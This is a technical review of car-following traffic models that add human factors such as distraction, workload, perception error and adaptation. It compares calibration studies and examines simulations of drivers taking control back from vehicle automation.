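The published version is inconsistent. According to one sentence, overloaded drivers increase their desired speed, but the equation below it reduces the speed. The equation for headway has a minus sign, so a positive $\beta_T$ would make an overloaded driver follow more closely. Elsewhere, van Lint and Calvert describe a lower desired speed and a longer headway, and report that both led to smaller accelerations and safer driving. To match that description, the headway equation needs either a plus sign or a negative $\beta_T$. Modellers can check the signs in the Matlab code that van Lint and Calvert have published for all their experiments.

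In the worked case, $\varepsilon_{TS}$ is 0.5. If both $\beta$ values were 0.4, the desired speed would fall from 35 to 28 m/s and the desired headway would rise from 1.2 to 1.44 s. The driver who overestimates gaps would then accelerate at 2.22 m/s² instead of 2.42, still faster than without the distraction. If $\beta_v$ were 0.9, an example value van Lint and Calvert mention, the desired speed would fall to 19.25 m/s. The driver would already be above that speed and would brake at about 0.5 m/s².

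In Van Lint and Calvert's simulations, drivers can misjudge the road, but they always recognise when they are overloaded, because the model uses actual saturation in place of perceived risk. In Fuller's model, drivers can be overloaded without realising it. Van Lint and Calvert say their framework could easily separate perceived risk from actual saturation, but their simulations do not.

### What the distraction did to traffic

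Van Lint and Calvert simulated 15 minutes of traffic on a 3 km single-lane road, including a period when the road was nearly at full capacity. They ran 72 simulations with different combinations of effects and ordinary reaction times of 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1 s. Without any effects from the distraction, the vehicles spent a total of 456 minutes on the road.

In the first scenario, distraction caused only perception errors. Congestion appeared only when at least some drivers underestimated gaps. With an ordinary reaction time of 0.5 s, the total time rose to 486 minutes when half the drivers underestimated gaps and half overestimated them. It rose to 604 minutes when all drivers underestimated gaps, and to 660 minutes, with stop-and-go waves, when they also underestimated speed differences. Misjudging speed differences alone did not cause congestion, because those differences were small.

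The second scenario added the attention lag, which led to a chain of rear-end collisions. One driver passed the accident site safely despite a total reaction time of well over 1 s, because underestimating the gap left a larger safety margin. Two cars behind, a driver who overestimated the gap hit the car in front, even though the time to collision (how long the cars would take to collide if neither changed speed) had seemed to leave enough time to respond. In these simulations, a low time to collision was neither necessary nor sufficient for a crash, although analysts often use it as a sign of danger.

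In the third scenario, drivers also adapted their desired speed, their headway or both. This made driving safer but caused heavy congestion. Reducing the desired speed had a larger effect than lengthening the headway. In the fourth scenario, drivers had different capacities, and cars left the accident site in small groups separated by longer gaps.

Collisions occurred in every simulation with an ordinary reaction time of 1 s, and in some with 0.2 or 0.5 s. These collisions are weak evidence of how dangerous roadside accidents are to passing drivers, because the simulated drivers did not anticipate, and anticipation would have offset part of their reaction time. The simulations are more useful for showing which assumptions matter. Whether drivers overestimated or underestimated gaps determined whether distraction led to traffic delays or crashes, so researchers would need to measure the direction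 of this error before using the model to predict safety.

### Adding adaptation as a separate rule

Kashifi builds a simpler model from the same ideas. It defines task saturation as $vT/s$, the ratio of desired to current headway, and adds a term for adaptation to the IDM+:

$$\dot v = a\,\min\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{4},\;1-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^{2},\;1-\frac{1}{1-\delta}\left(\frac{vT}{s}\right)^{\gamma}\right]$$

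The driver follows whichever term gives the lowest acceleration. The existing terms cover free driving and car following, so the adaptation term matters only when it gives a lower acceleration than they do. The parameter $\delta$ represents a driver's sensitivity to risk and ranges from 0 to 0.9 in the calibration.

Suppose two drivers are each travelling at 20 m/s, 32 m behind a leader at the same speed. Both have a maximum acceleration of 1 m/s², a desired headway of 1.2 s and a standstill distance of 2 m, and $\gamma$ is 3, its most common fitted value. The driver with a $\delta$ of 0.2 follows the ordinary car-following term and accelerates at 0.34 m/s², while the driver with a $\delta$ of 0.8 adapts and brakes at 1.11 m/s².

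Kashifi places $1/(1-\delta)$ outside the power, whereas Saifuzzaman and colleagues place it inside. But Kashifi's formula for steady driving gives a speed of $(1-\delta)s/T$, which is correct only if $1/(1-\delta)$ is inside the power or $\gamma$ is 1. With $\delta$ = 0.6 and $\gamma$ = 3, the steady gap at a speed of 20 m/s is about 33 m under Kashifi's acceleration equation but 60 m under the steady-driving formula. The steady-driving formula therefore greatly exaggerates how much cautious drivers would reduce road capacity.

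Kashifi calibrated the model on the simulator data from Saifuzzaman and colleagues and on 396 pairs of vehicles from a Californian freeway. The model fitted spacing better than the IDM+ on both datasets, with average validation errors of 2.32 m against 3.21 m for distracted simulator drivers and 4.81 m against 5.32 m on the freeway.

The equation has no variable for distraction. In Kashifi's illustration, a phone call increases task demand and triggers adaptation, but it cannot change $vT/s$ unless the driver first changes speed, gap or desired headway. Kashifi instead fitted separate parameters to the drives with and without a phone. The average desired headway rose from 1.29 to 1.55 s, while the average $\delta$ hardly changed (0.59 and 0.60). This suggests that $\delta$ may describe a lasting trait, though averages could hide changes in individual drivers. Kashifi also labels drivers on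 the basis of small differences in $\delta$, describing one with a value of 0.63 as risk-averse and another with 0.51 as risk-taking.

### Whether task difficulty is endogenous

Van Lint and Calvert treat Saifuzzaman and colleagues' task-difficulty term as endogenous, meaning that the simulation computes it. Kashifi calls the same term exogenous, arguing that it only scales an existing part of the equation and is not updated as the driver's state changes.

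Each description fits a different part of the model. The simulation recalculates $vT/s$ at every step, so difficulty rises when the gap shrinks. The driver then slows down and the gap grows, which reduces difficulty again. Multiplying an existing term does not prevent this feedback. But the modeller has to specify $\delta$ and $\varphi$, including when and where an impairment begins and how much harder, for example, a phone call makes following.

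Kashifi's own model has the same limitation, because $\delta$ is fixed for each fitted drive. Van Lint and Calvert instead specify where the accident is and how much attention it demands, and the simulation calculates the resulting errors, delays and adaptation. This is more useful for predicting the effects of a new distraction than a $\delta$ fitted to drivers who have already experienced it, provided that someone has measured the demand curve.

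### Using measured workload and awareness

Kummetha instead measures drivers' mental condition. The framework adds three "biobehavioural" inputs to the IDM: workload, situation awareness and level of activation, which is close to what other researchers call arousal. The data for these inputs came from 90 drivers who completed tasks of varying complexity in a simulator, one with a visual distraction. An eye tracker, a heart-rate monitor and brain-signal sensors recorded their responses, and the drivers also rated their own workload and awareness.

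This avoids inferring workload entirely from the driving that the model is supposed to explain. However, simulated drivers have no eye movements or heart rates to measure. To simulate a thousand new drivers, a modeller would have to assign each one a level of workload and awareness, or predict those levels from the traffic. Van Lint and Calvert's demand curves predict them from the traffic, but the curves are not based on comparable measurements. Researchers could use driving-simulator measurements to estimate the curves.

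### Which classes of factor the variables represent

The table sorts the main variables into the four classes from the takeover research.

| Class | Variables in these models |
|---|---|
| Demographic factors | none |
| Personal traits | usual desired speed and headway; task capacity, where it represents skill; a fixed tendency to over- or underestimate gaps; Kashifi's risk sensitivity |
| Driver states | distraction; Kummetha's level of activation |
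| Cognitive constructs | task difficulty and task saturation; awareness; workload; perceived risk in the model of Saifuzzaman and colleagues |

Reaction time and perception error don't fit into any one class, because a trait, a state or a construct can produce them. The symbol $\delta$ belongs to two classes, because Saifuzzaman and colleagues use it for the risk that a driver perceives from a current impairment, while Kashifi uses it for a driver's personal sensitivity to risk.

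Demographic factors are the only class without a variable. Saifuzzaman found that headway differed by gender and licence type, but neither appears in the task-difficulty formula.

The models have variables for driver states, but these cover little beyond distraction. Van Lint and Calvert's notation allows capacity to change over time, so a modeller could reduce it for a driver who is getting tired. However, their simulations keep capacity constant, and their equations don't include a rate at which fatigue would lower it. The models also have no variable for trust in automation, because their human drivers control their own cars throughout.

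## Whether human-factors additions make traffic models more accurate

Several of these extended models fit recorded driving better than the rules they extend, but a better fit is weak evidence that their psychological assumptions are correct.

### What a good fit can hide

Every extra parameter lets calibration match a recording more closely, including its measurement errors and one-off events. This overfitting makes a model look more accurate on the drives used for calibration than it will be on new ones.

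A model can fit the data almost perfectly with the wrong parameters. Dutruel's (2025) master's thesis at Delft, *A Systematic Implementation and Validation of Distractions in TCI Traffic Models*, used van Lint and Calvert's framework to simulate drivers with known parameters, then tried to recover those parameters from the simulated trajectories (records of position and speed over time). In the two cases below, the average headway error was at most 0.2%, but the estimated standstill distance was badly wrong.

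| Parameters | Standstill distance | Desired headway | Desired gap at 22.5 m/s | Desired gap at 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 8 m | 1.2 s | 35 m | 14 m |
| Recovered from a drive with one slowdown | 1.71 m | 1.48 s | 35 m | 9 m |
| Recovered from a longer drive with two slowdowns and a distraction | 11.17 m | 1.06 s | 35 m | 16 m |

The desired gap here is the standstill distance plus speed times headway, with no adjustment for overload. The errors in standstill distance and headway cancel at 22.5 m/s, and the simulated cars mostly travelled at motorway speeds. In a slow queue, the three parameter sets would produce different gaps. Modellers call such parameters non-identifiable because the available data cannot determine them separately.

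Psychological mechanisms can be equally hard to separate. In the IDM and IDM+, the gap affects acceleration only through the ratio of the desired gap to the perceived gap. So a driver who perceives every gap as 20% shorter than it is accelerates exactly like one who perceives gaps correctly but wants 25% more space. In the opening example, both would accelerate at 1.67 m/s². A task difficulty of 1.25 in the model of Saifuzzaman and colleagues is a third possible explanation, because it also multiplies the desired gap by 1.25. Displaying the true distance might change the behaviour of the driver who misperceives gaps, but it would give no new information to the driver who wants more space.

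Van Lint and Calvert found the same ambiguity in traffic along a whole road, where underestimated gaps and deliberate adaptation both caused congestion at the accident site. Trajectories don't include the gap a driver perceived or the gap the driver wanted, so more trajectories of the same kind would not show which explanation is correct.

### Comparing 800 versions of one model

The largest test so far is in *How do human factors affect the explanatory power of driver models?* (Punzo, Iannelli and colleagues, 2026). They follow the philosopher Karl Popper's view that a theory gains support by passing tests it could have failed. Popper complained that Alfred Adler's psychology could explain any behaviour, and Punzo and colleagues see a similar danger in driver models.

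They began with five versions of the IDM, including the original, the IDM+ and a new one called the M-IDM. The M-IDM is identical to the original while the gap is at least as long as the driver wants. When the gap is too short and the car is above a critical speed, the driver brakes at or above the comfortable deceleration.

To each version they added every possible combination of the following options, which is called a full factorial design.

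| Addition | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Delay in perception | none; fixed; or growing as awareness falls (either delay with or without temporal anticipation) | 5 |
| Errors in perception | none; fixed; growing as awareness falls; or drifting at random | 4 |
| Spatial anticipation | none; or a response to three vehicles ahead | 2 |
| Adaptation | none; task difficulty from Saifuzzaman and colleagues; a longer headway under overload, from van Lint and Calvert; or random changes in desired headway | 4 |

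This gives 5 × 4 × 2 × 4 = 160 variants of each version, or 800 in all. The researchers calibrated every variant separately to each of 109 car trajectories: 35 from the United States, 40 from Germany and 34 from Japan. They excluded recordings shorter than 30 s and any in which the driver or one of the three vehicles ahead changed lanes.

Researchers usually compare the spread of errors over all trajectories, which can hide consistent differences. Suppose one model has errors of 4%, 14% and 29% on three trajectories and another has 5%, 15% and 30%. The two spreads look almost alike, although the first model wins every time. Punzo and colleagues therefore compared the models on one trajectory at a time, using the score

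$$\varepsilon = \frac{E - E_{\min}}{E_{\text{median}} - E_{\min}}$$

where $E$ is the model's error in spacing and speed, $E_{\min}$ is the lowest error of any model on that trajectory and $E_{\text{median}}$ is the median. The best model scores 0 and the median model scores 1. If the best error is 8% and the median 12%, a model with an error of 10% scores 0.5.

From these scores they calculated two measures of "verisimilitude", Popper's term for closeness to the truth. VS1 is the share of trajectories on which a model is the best minus the share on which it is the worst. VS2 also counts the margins. It adds up how far the model beats its rivals when it is the best and subtracts how far it trails them when it is the worst. The table shows the results for the five versions without human-factors additions.

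| Version | Times best | Times worst | VS1 | VS2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 10 | 44 | −0.31 | −616 |
| IDM+ | 18 | 16 | 0.02 | 130 |
| Improved IDM | 3 | 39 | −0.33 | −206 |
| Improved IDM, later variant | 21 | 7 | 0.13 | 73 |
| M-IDM | 57 | 3 | 0.49 | 259 |

The M-IDM led on both measures overall and had the highest VS1 in each of the three countries. However, both measures depend on which models are compared. Adding a near-copy of the M-IDM would reduce its wins and lower its VS1 without making it less accurate.

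The researchers also tested robustness with a sensitivity analysis. They varied the parameters and the leader's trajectory together, and calculated how much of the variation in error involved the trajectory. A small share means the model's accuracy depends little on which drive it reproduces. The original IDM was the most robust version, despite its low accuracy, and the M-IDM was second.

### Which additions improved the fit

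All four kinds of addition improved the M-IDM. The table shows the best option of each kind when added alone. Improvement is measured as the reduction in the 85th percentile of the score, the value that 85% of trajectories score below.

| Addition to the M-IDM | Improvement | Extra parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Perception error that grows as awareness falls | 34% | 10 |
| Delay that grows as awareness falls, with temporal anticipation | 32% | 10 |
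| Random changes in desired headway | 27% | 6 |
| Spatial anticipation | 20% | 2 |

Spatial anticipation gave the most improvement per parameter. The best combination of three additions, which excluded adaptation, improved the score by 70%. Any two of those three improved it by 50% to 54%, and all four additions improved it by 81%.

Together, the additions reduced the score slightly more than their separate effects would predict, if each removes the same share of whatever the others leave. On that assumption, the total reduction would be 74%. Punzo and colleagues describe the combined effect as less than additive because they compare it with the sum of the separate improvements, which they put at 109% (the four figures actually add up to 113%). A simple sum is a poor standard, because no combination could reduce the score by more than 100%.

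These percentages also measure how much the gap to the best competing model shrank, so they overstate how far the errors fell. If the best model had an error of 8% on some trajectory and the plain M-IDM had 20%, closing 81% of the gap would leave an error of about 10%, a reduction of only about half.

A more serious limitation is that all these results come from trajectories to which the researchers had fitted the models. They considered the recordings too short to split between calibration and validation, and acknowledged that validation errors would have been more informative. Their preferred variant adds 17 human-factors parameters to the M-IDM's seven, and the German recordings last only 40 s on average. Sensitivity analysis shows whether accuracy depends on the trajectory, but not whether parameters fitted to one drive would predict another.

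With one of the five versions, the best variants scored identically whichever of the three forms of adaptation they used, and Punzo and colleagues say overfitting may be the reason. For the M-IDM, the most effective single form of adaptation was random variation in desired headway, which involves no task demand or perceived risk. Letting headway vary over time therefore improves the fit, but this does not show that drivers vary it because they are overloaded.

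The best support for the additions comes from a test on road capacity, which the researchers had not used to calibrate the models. They simulated groups of 20 cars with parameters based on the fitted ones. The plain M-IDM overestimated capacity in the American and German data, whereas two of the best extended variants agreed well with measurements in all three datasets. Results for the speed of traffic waves were mixed. In the German data only the preferred variant matched the observed speed, and in the Japanese data neither the M-IDM nor the two variants did.

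### What the fitted models did in emergencies

The researchers also simulated a lead vehicle braking at 9 m/s² to a stop. A variant was unsuitable for safety studies if it never crashed in this test under any parameter values. They then ran the variants with realistic parameters behind lead vehicles that drove normally, and counted rear-end collisions.

Most variants had at least one collision per 1,000 km, about 10,000 times the real rate on the largest Italian motorway network between 2017 and 2021. A few variants with adaptation but no delay, perception error or anticipation had no collisions in ordinary traffic, but they could crash when the vehicle ahead braked hard.

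Spatial anticipation made collisions about ten times as frequent, although looking further ahead should help drivers avoid them. The tested formula replaces the gap to the vehicle ahead with a weighted average of several gaps. If a driver is 10 m behind the next car and the gaps further ahead are 20 m and 60 m, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 make the driver behave as though the gap were 23 m. The formula therefore represents anticipation badly, even though it improved the fit most for the complexity it added and is part of the preferred variant.

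Poorly identified parameters may also have contributed to the collisions. The researchers drew new drivers from a distribution based on the fitted parameters, which preserves correlations between parameters but does not rule out unusual combinations. In Dutruel's example, each wrong standstill distance came with a headway that compensated for it. A new driver with both the shorter distance (1.71 m) and the shorter headway (1.06 s) would want a gap of only 26 m at 22.5 m/s, instead of 35 m.

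Punzo and colleagues found that the parameters that most affected accuracy, especially constant errors in perceived speed and spacing, were also the ones most closely linked to collisions. They conclude that accuracy in ordinary driving conflicts with realistic behaviour in emergencies, so modellers must look for the best compromises between the two (Pareto optimisation). The shared parameters alone do not prove a conflict, because one set of values could in principle suit both goals. Stronger evidence is that values fitted to ordinary driving produced such unrealistic collision rates. The recordings contain essentially no collisions, so they provide little information about how drivers behave in an emergency.

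### The i4Driving project

The study was part of i4Driving, an EU-funded project that ran from October 2022 to September 2025, according to TUM's *i4Driving*. The project, whose scientific coordinator is Punzo, aimed to build a library of driver models that could serve as a human baseline for judging the safety of automated vehicles. *A model library of driving behaviours*, an article from CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, predicted that the models would be ready for this use as soon as the project ended.

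The variants tested in 2026 crash too often to be used yet for judging the safety of automated vehicles. If simulated people crash 10,000 times as often as real people, an automated vehicle that crashes 1,000 times as often as real people would look ten times safer than the simulated ones.

The project's other outputs, listed in CORDIS's *Integrated 4D driver modelling under uncertainty*, include data from field experiments and public reports. The reports cover testable hypotheses about awareness, workload and tactical driving, and lane-changing models that include tailgating and moving out of another driver's way. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich planned to test hypotheses in field experiments before adding them to the model, and to run further tests afterwards to calibrate and validate it.

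### Distraction in three stages

Dutruel used data from an i4Driving simulator experiment to test a more general way of modelling distraction, which has three stages:

- The trigger determines when, where and for whom a distraction begins. A phone call, for instance, affects one driver from the first ring.
- The intensity is how much the distraction demands of that driver. It depends on the distraction itself, the driver's sensitivity and current task saturation, and whether the distraction is sudden.
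- The effect is the resulting change in the driver's reaction time, task demand, preferences or awareness.

Dutruel added these stages and a reduction in maximum acceleration during distraction to van Lint and Calvert's framework. Dutruel used data from the i4Driving experiment at the University of Naples Federico II. In it, 32 people drove on a simulated motorway with and without a visual puzzle, which they could work on whenever they felt able to. The model treated them as distracted while they looked at the puzzle screen and for 2 s afterwards. Dutruel also used data on handheld phone calls from the simulator experiment that Saifuzzaman and colleagues had studied.

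The table compares the accuracy of simulated headways, defined as 100% minus the average percentage error. For the "fitted" columns, Dutruel calibrated each model to each driver separately. For the "new drivers" columns, Dutruel averaged the parameters of 20 drivers and tested the averages on the other 12. The figures are means over three random splits of the drivers.

| Model | Puzzle, fitted | Puzzle, new drivers | Phone, fitted | Phone, new drivers |
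|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original IDM | 86.7% | 79.6% | 92.7% | 80.8% |
| Saifuzzaman and colleagues | 86.0% | 78.8% | 91.8% | 74.4% |
| Van Lint and Calvert | 85.8% | 79.4% | 92.7% | 81.2% |
| Dutruel | 86.8% | 78.6% | 94.1% | 78.9% |

When fitted to individual phone calls, Dutruel's model reproduced headway significantly better than the other three. With new drivers, it lost this advantage over both the IDM and van Lint and Calvert's model, which is consistent with overfitting. The IDM, which has no variable for distraction, did about as well as any of the others. Dutruel concludes that the main benefits of the three stages are flexibility and a systematic approach, rather than better performance.

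The test put the human-factors models at a disadvantage for several reasons. Dutruel's calibration kept only eight candidate parameter sets at a time, compared with 1,000 in the study by Punzo and colleagues, and one unusually good fit did not recur when Dutruel repeated the search. Averaged parameters may not describe any real driver, which matters more for models meant to capture individual reactions. The drivers in Naples also kept headways of about 5 s while following, well beyond the 3 s at which van Lint and Calvert's demand curve levels off, so the data barely tested that part of the model.

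Another problem was that Dutruel's simulated drivers wanted a shorter headway when overloaded, as in van Lint and Calvert's printed equation. As a result, in one low-speed example, the simulated driver sped up during distraction while the real driver slowed down. Punzo and colleagues used the version in which overloaded drivers want a longer headway, so the two studies tested opposite forms of adaptation.

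A model that does not react at all can also have a lower error than one that reacts at the right moment. Dutruel found that the human-factors models sometimes changed speed at the right moment but by the wrong amount, which left the simulated car out of position for the rest of the drive. The IDM produced a smoother trajectory that missed the reaction, but it often scored better. A separate score for the timing of reactions would show whether a model reacted at the right moment, even if its overall error was large.

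### Using a model before measuring its parameters

Van Lint and Calvert accept that full verification of their framework is "virtually impossible at the moment", because there is too little general evidence about the mechanisms and their parameters. They argue that the framework is still useful for working out what different hypotheses imply. The framework also keeps the driving rule and the psychology in separate layers, so researchers can calibrate one human factor at a time.

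This is a reasonable defence when a simulation produces a prediction that could be shown to be wrong. For example, if measurements near a real accident site showed that drivers judged gaps correctly and did not adapt, the queue would need a different explanation from the one in van Lint and Calvert's framework. The defence does not justify using unmeasured parameters to predict how many people will crash.

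Punzo and colleagues call for open recordings of natural driving that include data from inside the car and details of the surrounding traffic. The table suggests how such data could distinguish between explanations when trajectories alone cannot.

| Competing explanations | Useful data | What would distinguish them |
|---|---|---|
| The driver underestimates gaps, or deliberately leaves more space | distance estimates during distraction, in a simulator | estimates become shorter only if perception is responsible |
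| The driver looked away, or looked at the road but processed it slowly | eye tracking and the moment the leader starts to brake | slow processing delays the response even when the driver is looking at the road |
| The driver is habitually cautious, or is reacting to a distraction | several drives by the same person, with and without the distraction | a habit persists when the distraction is absent |
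| The driver wants a long standstill distance, or a long headway | following at many speeds, including in queues | standstill distance matters most at low speeds |

More sensors will not make a model more accurate unless the experiment also changes the driver's condition enough to measure. In the Naples experiment, researchers recorded drivers' gaze and calculated their effort from heart rate, pupil size, eyelid opening and brain signals. Average effort was the same with and without the optional puzzle used to distract drivers, and using pupil size to adjust the intensity of distraction did not improve Dutruel's model. Either the effort measure was a poor guide to task demand or the puzzle was too easy, so Dutruel recommends repeating the experiment with a harder or compulsory task. Researchers could then calibrate a model to each person's undistracted drives and use gaze data to predict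 the distracted drive before fitting any parameters to that drive.

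## Simulating the return of control from automation to driver

The drivers in those tests were already in control when the puzzle or the phone call began, whereas before a takeover the automation has been driving and the person may have been reading. Several assumptions of the manual-driving models therefore do not hold during a takeover.

In Fuller's account, drivers keep demand manageable by choosing their own speed and headway, but before a takeover the automation makes these choices. Suppose the automation follows 1 s behind the car ahead, while the driver would prefer 1.8 s. In the simplest form of Saifuzzaman and colleagues' formula, task difficulty is the desired headway divided by the current headway, so it is 1.8 as soon as the driver takes control. A manual driver would normally have dropped back long before task difficulty got that high.

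Van Lint and Calvert's simulated drivers are fully aware until a distraction overloads them, and they recover as soon as the overload ends. But a driver who was reading when the automation hands back control starts with little awareness and has to find out where the other vehicles are, which takes time even in light traffic.

*Toward Computational Simulations of Behavior During Automated Driving Takeovers* (McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues, 2019) divides a takeover into physical, visual and cognitive processes that overlap in time. The driver moves their hands and feet to the controls, looks back at the road and scans it, and chooses an action. The slowest process determines when the driver is ready. If moving the hands takes 1.5 s, and looking and deciding take 2.5 s, moving the hands faster doesn't make the driver ready any sooner. A driver who is eating may instead be delayed by the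 physical process, because they decide to brake before finding somewhere to put the food. To avoid a crash, the driver must finish all three processes and carry out an effective manoeuvre within the time budget.

### Whether capacity shrinks when demand is low

In their theory of malleable attentional resources, Young and Stanton propose that capacity shrinks when demand stays low. If they are right, a takeover that would normally be manageable could overload even a rested driver who was watching the road.

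Young and Stanton tested the theory in a driving simulator in 2002. The car automated speed, steering, both or neither, and participants compared rotated figures whenever they had attention to spare. As the automation did more, participants gave fewer correct answers per second spent looking at the figures, and Young and Stanton concluded that attentional capacity had shrunk.

People with little else to do may have looked at the figures more slowly. Ten correct answers in 20 s of looking is a rate of 0.5 per second, while the same ten in 30 s is only 0.33, even with no loss of capacity. Alternatively, drivers may put in less effort when a task seems easy, which is how Matthews and Desmond explained poor steering by tired drivers on straight roads. The difference matters for design because a warning might restore effort immediately but could not instantly restore lost capacity.

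Existing results do not settle whether drivers respond slowly after automation because their capacity has shrunk or for another reason, such as lost awareness or reduced effort. Saxby and colleagues found slower braking and steering after people had monitored an automated car, but those people had also lost interest and concentration. Lu, Happee and colleagues (2016), in *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving*, cite a meta-analysis of 18 experiments in which people performed worse after a failure if the system had been more highly automated. Either shrinking capacity or lost awareness could explain this. A better test would offer drivers a reward for responding quickly after a dull drive. If they still responded slowly, reduced effort would be a less likely explanation.

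### Who starts a transition and who ends in control

A simulation also has to specify what kind of transition occurs. Lu and colleagues classify transitions of control by who starts them, who is in control afterwards and whether they are optional or mandatory. They assume that automation has no preferences, so only drivers can start optional transitions. This leaves six types.

| Who starts it | Who ends in control | Optional or mandatory | Example |
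|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Driver | Optional | switching off adaptive cruise control on a quiet motorway |
| Driver | Driver | Mandatory | noticing that the automation has failed without a warning |
| Driver | Automation | Optional | switching on adaptive cruise control |
| Driver | Automation | Mandatory | joining a convoy that only automated vehicles may enter |
| Automation | Driver | Mandatory | a takeover request at the limit of the system |
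| Automation | Automation | Mandatory | emergency braking when a manual driver does not react |

Lu and colleagues call a transition "active" if whoever starts it also ends up in control, and "passive" otherwise. They consider passive transitions more dangerous because whoever receives control may be unprepared. Failures without a warning are an exception, since the transition counts as active because the driver starts it, but a driver who notices the failure late may be less prepared than one who received a request to take over.

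The scheme covers only completed transitions, so it has no category for a driver who never responds. It does separate transitions of control from changes in monitoring, so two people in identical automated cars are in different "driving states" if only one is watching the road. A modeller needs to know whether the driver is watching to set the driver's initial awareness, and the car's official level of automation does not provide this information.

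### Adding automation to the demand-and-capacity framework

*A generic multi-level framework for microscopic traffic simulation with automated vehicles* (Calvert and van Arem, 2020) extends van Lint and Calvert's framework to cover takeovers. It adds an automated control system that can perform some or all of the driving tasks. The system has its own sensors, which may be imperfect, but no limit on task capacity.

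While the system drives, the human only has to monitor it, so the extension multiplies the demand of car following by 0.85 for Levels 1 and 2, 0.5 for Level 3 and 0.25 for Levels 4 and 5. A takeover adds a separate task whose demand starts at 1.2 and falls linearly to zero. Because a standard driver's capacity is 1, an unexpected takeover overloads the driver even on an empty road.

Calvert and van Arem also changed the awareness curve to allow for inattention. Awareness is now 0.5 when saturation is zero and rises to 1 at a saturation of 0.5. Above that, the curve is the same as van Lint and Calvert's. Underload therefore reduces awareness, but capacity stays constant, so the model does not include Young and Stanton's theory.

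The table applies the published values to a standard driver in a Level 3 car with a headway of 2.4 s. Manual following at this headway has a demand of 0.56. The last two columns apply only when the driver is in control.

| Moment | Total demand | Awareness | Error in perceived gap | Added reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the request | 0.28 | 0.78 | – | – |
| At the request | 1.76 | 0.60 | 40% | 0.56 s |
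| Halfway through the takeover task | 1.16 | 0.85 | 15% | 0.21 s |
| Four fifths of the way through | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0% | 0 s |

In this example, awareness falls when the request arrives, but in Calvert and van Arem's written description, based on takeover experiments, an inattentive driver becomes more alert between the request and the transfer of control. Calvert and van Arem considered a separate term for earlier inattention but left it out, so the equations give the same result for a driver who has been watching the road as for one who has been watching a film. Recovery depends on how long the modeller sets the takeover task to last, rather than on how much the driver has to look at.

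The simulated drivers also respond too quickly to represent many real takeovers. Awareness cannot fall below 0.5, which limits the added reaction time to 0.7 s, half of its 1.4 s maximum. With a physical lag of 0.6 s, the longest possible reaction time is 1.3 s, whereas mean takeover times in experiments have ranged up to almost 20 s.

### An emergency stop and a stretch of missing lane markings

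Calvert and van Arem simulated two situations on a single lane. In the first, a vehicle brakes hard to a standstill and moves off again within a second. The automated car behind it begins to brake, then returns control to its driver because the required deceleration is too high. The table shows the lowest time to collision for the automated car and for the manually driven car behind it.

| Vehicles per hour | Initial headway | Automated car after takeover | Manual car behind it |
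|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 4.0 s | 1.8 s | 3.4 s |
| 1,200 | 3.0 s | 0.9 s | 1.7 s |
| 1,500 | 2.4 s | collision | simulation stopped |

Only one of the two cars was directly behind the vehicle that stopped, so comparing them is unfair. Calvert and van Arem therefore repeated the busiest scenario with only manual drivers. There were no crashes, and the lowest time to collision was 1.5 s.

The simulated situation came from an experiment by Zeeb and colleagues, which divided drivers into high-, medium- and low-risk groups according to how often they looked away from the road. The extension was supposed to simulate all three groups, but the published results compare traffic volumes instead, so they do not show whether the model reproduces the differences that Zeeb and colleagues measured.

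In the second situation, automated cars return control at a place where lane markings might be missing. Traffic is dense, at 2,200 vehicles per hour, and nothing blocks the road. Each driver brakes sharply on taking over and then recovers. When 10% of the cars were automated, this produced one minor wave of congestion. With larger shares, there were more waves, they were more severe, and journeys took longer.

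This result depends heavily on the assumption that drivers underestimate gaps. Suppose a driver takes over at 35 m/s, 57 m behind a leader at the same speed. Total demand is about 1.85 and awareness 0.56, so the driver perceives the gap as 32 m. The IDM+ then brakes at about 4.3 m/s², although the traffic has not changed. If the driver overestimated the gap by the same percentage, the error would cause no braking.

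In both situations the cars are Level 2 and the driver takes control at the moment of the request, so there is no time budget. Calvert and van Arem describe Level 3 as requiring continuous monitoring, whereas SAE's Level 3 allows the driver to look away. Applying the extension to SAE's Level 3 would require adding a period in which the automation keeps driving while the driver gets ready.

Calvert and van Arem describe many of their values as arbitrary. They chose the awareness parameters to produce the behaviour they expected, and they regard the traffic results as "purely indicative". They found few experiments that quantify workload and awareness well enough to use in a simulation, although many measure takeover time. They hope psychologists will supply better functions. Until then, the extension is useful for exploring how takeovers could disturb traffic, but not for estimating how often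 this will happen.

### Why evidence accumulation suits a deadline

In their 2019 review, McDonald and colleagues looked for existing models of how drivers respond in emergencies. They found that drivers respond to takeovers much as they do to emergencies in manual driving, but with a delay. Existing models of braking and steering may therefore be a reasonable starting point for simulating takeovers.

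The later report *Modeling Driver Behavior during Automated Vehicle Platooning Failures* (McDonald, Sarkar and colleagues, 2021) summarises the review's requirements for a takeover model. Among other things, the model should delay responses after automation, cover failures without a warning, include the effects of handheld tasks, and produce longer takeover times when the time budget is longer. Of the braking models reviewed, only evidence accumulation could reproduce the relationship between time budget and takeover time.

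A simplified case shows why. Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at constant speed, with a time budget of $B$ seconds before impact. The looming signal is 1 divided by the time left, so the evidence after $t$ seconds is

$$E(t) = \int_0^t \frac{du}{B-u} = \ln\frac{B}{B-t}$$

The driver responds when $E$ reaches a threshold $A$, which happens at $t = B(1-e^{-A})$, so for a given threshold the response time is proportional to the time budget $B$. With a threshold of 0.5, the driver responds after 2.0 s if the budget is 5 s and after 3.9 s if it is 10 s.

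If the driver looks away for the first second and gathers no evidence, the response times become 2.6 s and 4.5 s. The delay is only about 0.6 s, because the obstacle is closer and looms faster when the driver looks up.

This explanation applies only when something ahead looms as the driver approaches it. A request to take over before a motorway exit may come when the road ahead is clear, so the evidence must come from the request itself or from the driver's knowledge of the route. One model of such exits uses the Queuing Network-Model Human Processor, a general simulation of human information processing. It represents where drivers look, which task they put first, how aware they are and how much they trust the automation. It accounted for 97% of takeover response time in a preliminary simulator study, but has not yet been shown to predict responses on other roads.

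Other models combine several parts of a takeover. In one by Markkula and colleagues, the driver accumulates evidence for braking and for changing lanes, and looking away alters this accumulation. In Seppelt and Lee's model, the driver's response depends on what they believe the automation is doing. A driver who is correct responds to a takeover request immediately, while one who is mistaken reacts only to cues such as the time to collision.

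### Failures with and without a warning

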